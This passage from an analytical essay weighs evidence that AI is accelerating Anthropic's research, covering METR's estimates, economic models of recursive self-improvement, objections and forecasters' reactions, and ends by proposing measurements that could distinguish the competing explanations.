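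The share of work that AI automates doesn't convert directly into research speed. In Davidson's formula, automating 26% of tasks makes research 1.35 times as fast if AI only matches people and all the staff move to the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour and his usual assumption about bottlenecks, research becomes about 2.5 times as fast. If supervising Claude takes people as long as doing the work used to, there may be no gain.

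Research can also speed up while the share stays at zero. An assistant that helps a researcher find a bug in ten minutes instead of a day saves most of that day without leading any of the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting them, with few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would change soon. The index would therefore have missed much of the speed-up so far. It may be more useful as a warning of further acceleration, because the largest gains in Davidson's model come when people have very few tasks left.

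Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the figures cover only two dates, which is too few to establish the shape of the curve. If the Claude-led share of the work keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve, with the ratio of Claude-led work to other work still multiplying by 35 every six months, it reaches 92% in February 2027. Both dates could also be too early, because the last few tasks may be much harder than the rest.

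OpenAI's main research measure, its agents' success rate on real research tasks, has a similar limitation. It doesn't measure how well a company chooses the right tasks, checks the answers and combines them into a better model. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field, which suggests it doesn't think its present agents can.

### The case against a feedback loop

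Naam attributes the bend in Anthropic's curve to the company catching up with its rivals. Suppose the best score on an index rises 15 points a year, and a company that starts 8 points behind draws level over the next year. It gains 23 points, about 1.5 times the leader's pace, perhaps by adopting methods that others have already found. This kind of acceleration ends when the company catches up.

The latest public models are consistent with this. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index. If the two companies had started level and Anthropic had progressed twice as fast, it should be well ahead by now. But OpenAI may have accelerated too, and Anthropic may be keeping its best models to itself, so the tie is weak evidence.

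Another possibility is that most of the jump in scores came from one unusually large model, Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that this model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's previous best. If Anthropic used more compute than its trend implied, later progress could return to a slower pace. METR's finding on training compute counts against this explanation, and the unreleased models that followed Mythos raised the estimated acceleration.

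*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own index relative to Epoch AI's. METR's access doesn't fully remove this problem. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning works best on those tasks, so progress may have doubled there and risen much less elsewhere. But METR also says that the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

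METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. If a normal rate for that period would have been 30% higher, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. At the bottom of METR's confidence interval, it falls from 1.5 to less than 1.2, which would leave very little acceleration to attribute to AI.

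Each of these objections could account for part of the increase, and several could be true together. None explains why staff, code output and benchmark scores all changed in the same direction while the growth of training compute did not. AI has probably sped up Anthropic's research meaningfully, but the published evidence can't support a precise figure, and METR's 80% is best treated as an informed guess.

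### How strong is the loop?

Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists treat feedback as a matter of degree in their 2026 paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note for METR, two of them point out that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some use it whenever a model's abilities help improve models, which is almost certainly already happening at Anthropic. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth, or for AI research that needs no people.

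The economists avoid the term and break the feedback into separate links, then combine the links to see whether acceleration would sustain itself. The idea is easiest to see in Jones's equation, with the number of chips and human researchers fixed:

loop strength = φ × r

Here r is the returns to software research, and φ is the number of times effective research labour doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. If rφ is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. The usual calculation for fully automated research sets φ at 1, but while AI only assists people, φ could be much lower.

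Suppose that tripling software efficiency makes a company's researchers twice as productive overall. Then φ is log 2/log 3, or 0.63. If r is 1.2, the loop strength is 0.76 and the acceleration fades unless somebody adds more inputs. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the loop strength is 1.19 and the acceleration continues.

The economists are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. METR's work at Anthropic provides some of the first direct evidence. If METR's central figures are right, today's models have roughly doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, which is a substantial effect. But loop strength depends on how much the next improvement in models will add, which one measurement of the total speed-up doesn't show. The measurement also doesn't provide a new estimate of r, because outsiders can't examine Anthropic's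 own data on diminishing returns.

Many things could stop an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider shortages of data, compute for training or experiments, and compute to run the AI researchers. Models could also become much better at research without improving equally at other work. The two economists don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe the paper's numerical estimates as a very loose first draft.

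METR likewise found no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How forecasters responded

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote after reading the report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. thezvi changed his view only slightly because he had already expected something similar. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

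Paul Christiano, the main defender of a gradual takeoff in the earlier debate with Yudkowsky, has also become more urgent in his public warnings. In *AI #195*, Zvi writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and that Christiano went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to warn about this. The warning is compatible with his earlier position that self-improvement would begin at a pace people could observe. METR's finding looks a lot like that beginning, although people needed a special investigation to see it.

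It's weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may seem, because he also expected useful AI to come first and the best prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster quoted by thezvi, pointed to the same gap between internal and public models.

McCandlish's position is more cautious than most of these. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He also notes METR's view that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

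### Which measurements would separate the explanations?

The competing explanations make different predictions about the next year:

| Cause of the acceleration | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| One unusually large model | Growth returns to the old rate |
| Catching up with rivals | Growth slows to the rivals' rate once Anthropic is level |
| More staff or experiments | Growth slows when hiring and experiment compute stop accelerating |
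| A new training method | Growth slows as the easy gains run out, mostly on tasks that suit the method |
| AI labour with weak feedback | Growth stays faster than before but stops accelerating |
| AI labour with strong feedback | Growth keeps accelerating even if other inputs don't |

Benchmark scores alone will probably not distinguish the last two rows within a year. METR's confidence interval for a full year of data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so progress that stays at double the old rate could easily look like progress that rises to triple. Companies would need to publish scores with training compute, experiment compute and headcount so that outsiders could check whether progress was outpacing its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of this kind that they would like AI companies to release.

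OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. It published how the perplexity of its models after the main stage of training has improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same, Zvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity equals e<sup>loss</sup>, so a fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.92 lowers it from about 7.2 to 6.8. It can still measure progress after models have solved a benchmark's hardest questions. If a company reported it for a fixed amount of training compute and a fixed body of text, the trend would isolate improvements in algorithms, though it would miss everything that models learn from reinforcement learning.

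A company could test the effect of AI labour more directly by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams a month before other teams get it. This avoids asking people to work without any AI, which many would refuse to do. Comparing what the teams discovered would show how much one generation of AI adds over the previous one, which loop strength depends on. A month may be too short for discoveries to show up, but the company could repeat the comparison with every new model.

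Deliberate delays will make the coming data harder to interpret. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. If progress stopped for six weeks of a year and otherwise ran at twice the old rate, the average for the year would be about 1.8 times the old rate. If the researchers and their AI assistants keep finding improvements during the delay, the next model could instead show an unusually large jump. Neither result would reveal much about feedback unless Anthropic also disclosed how much research it did during the delay.
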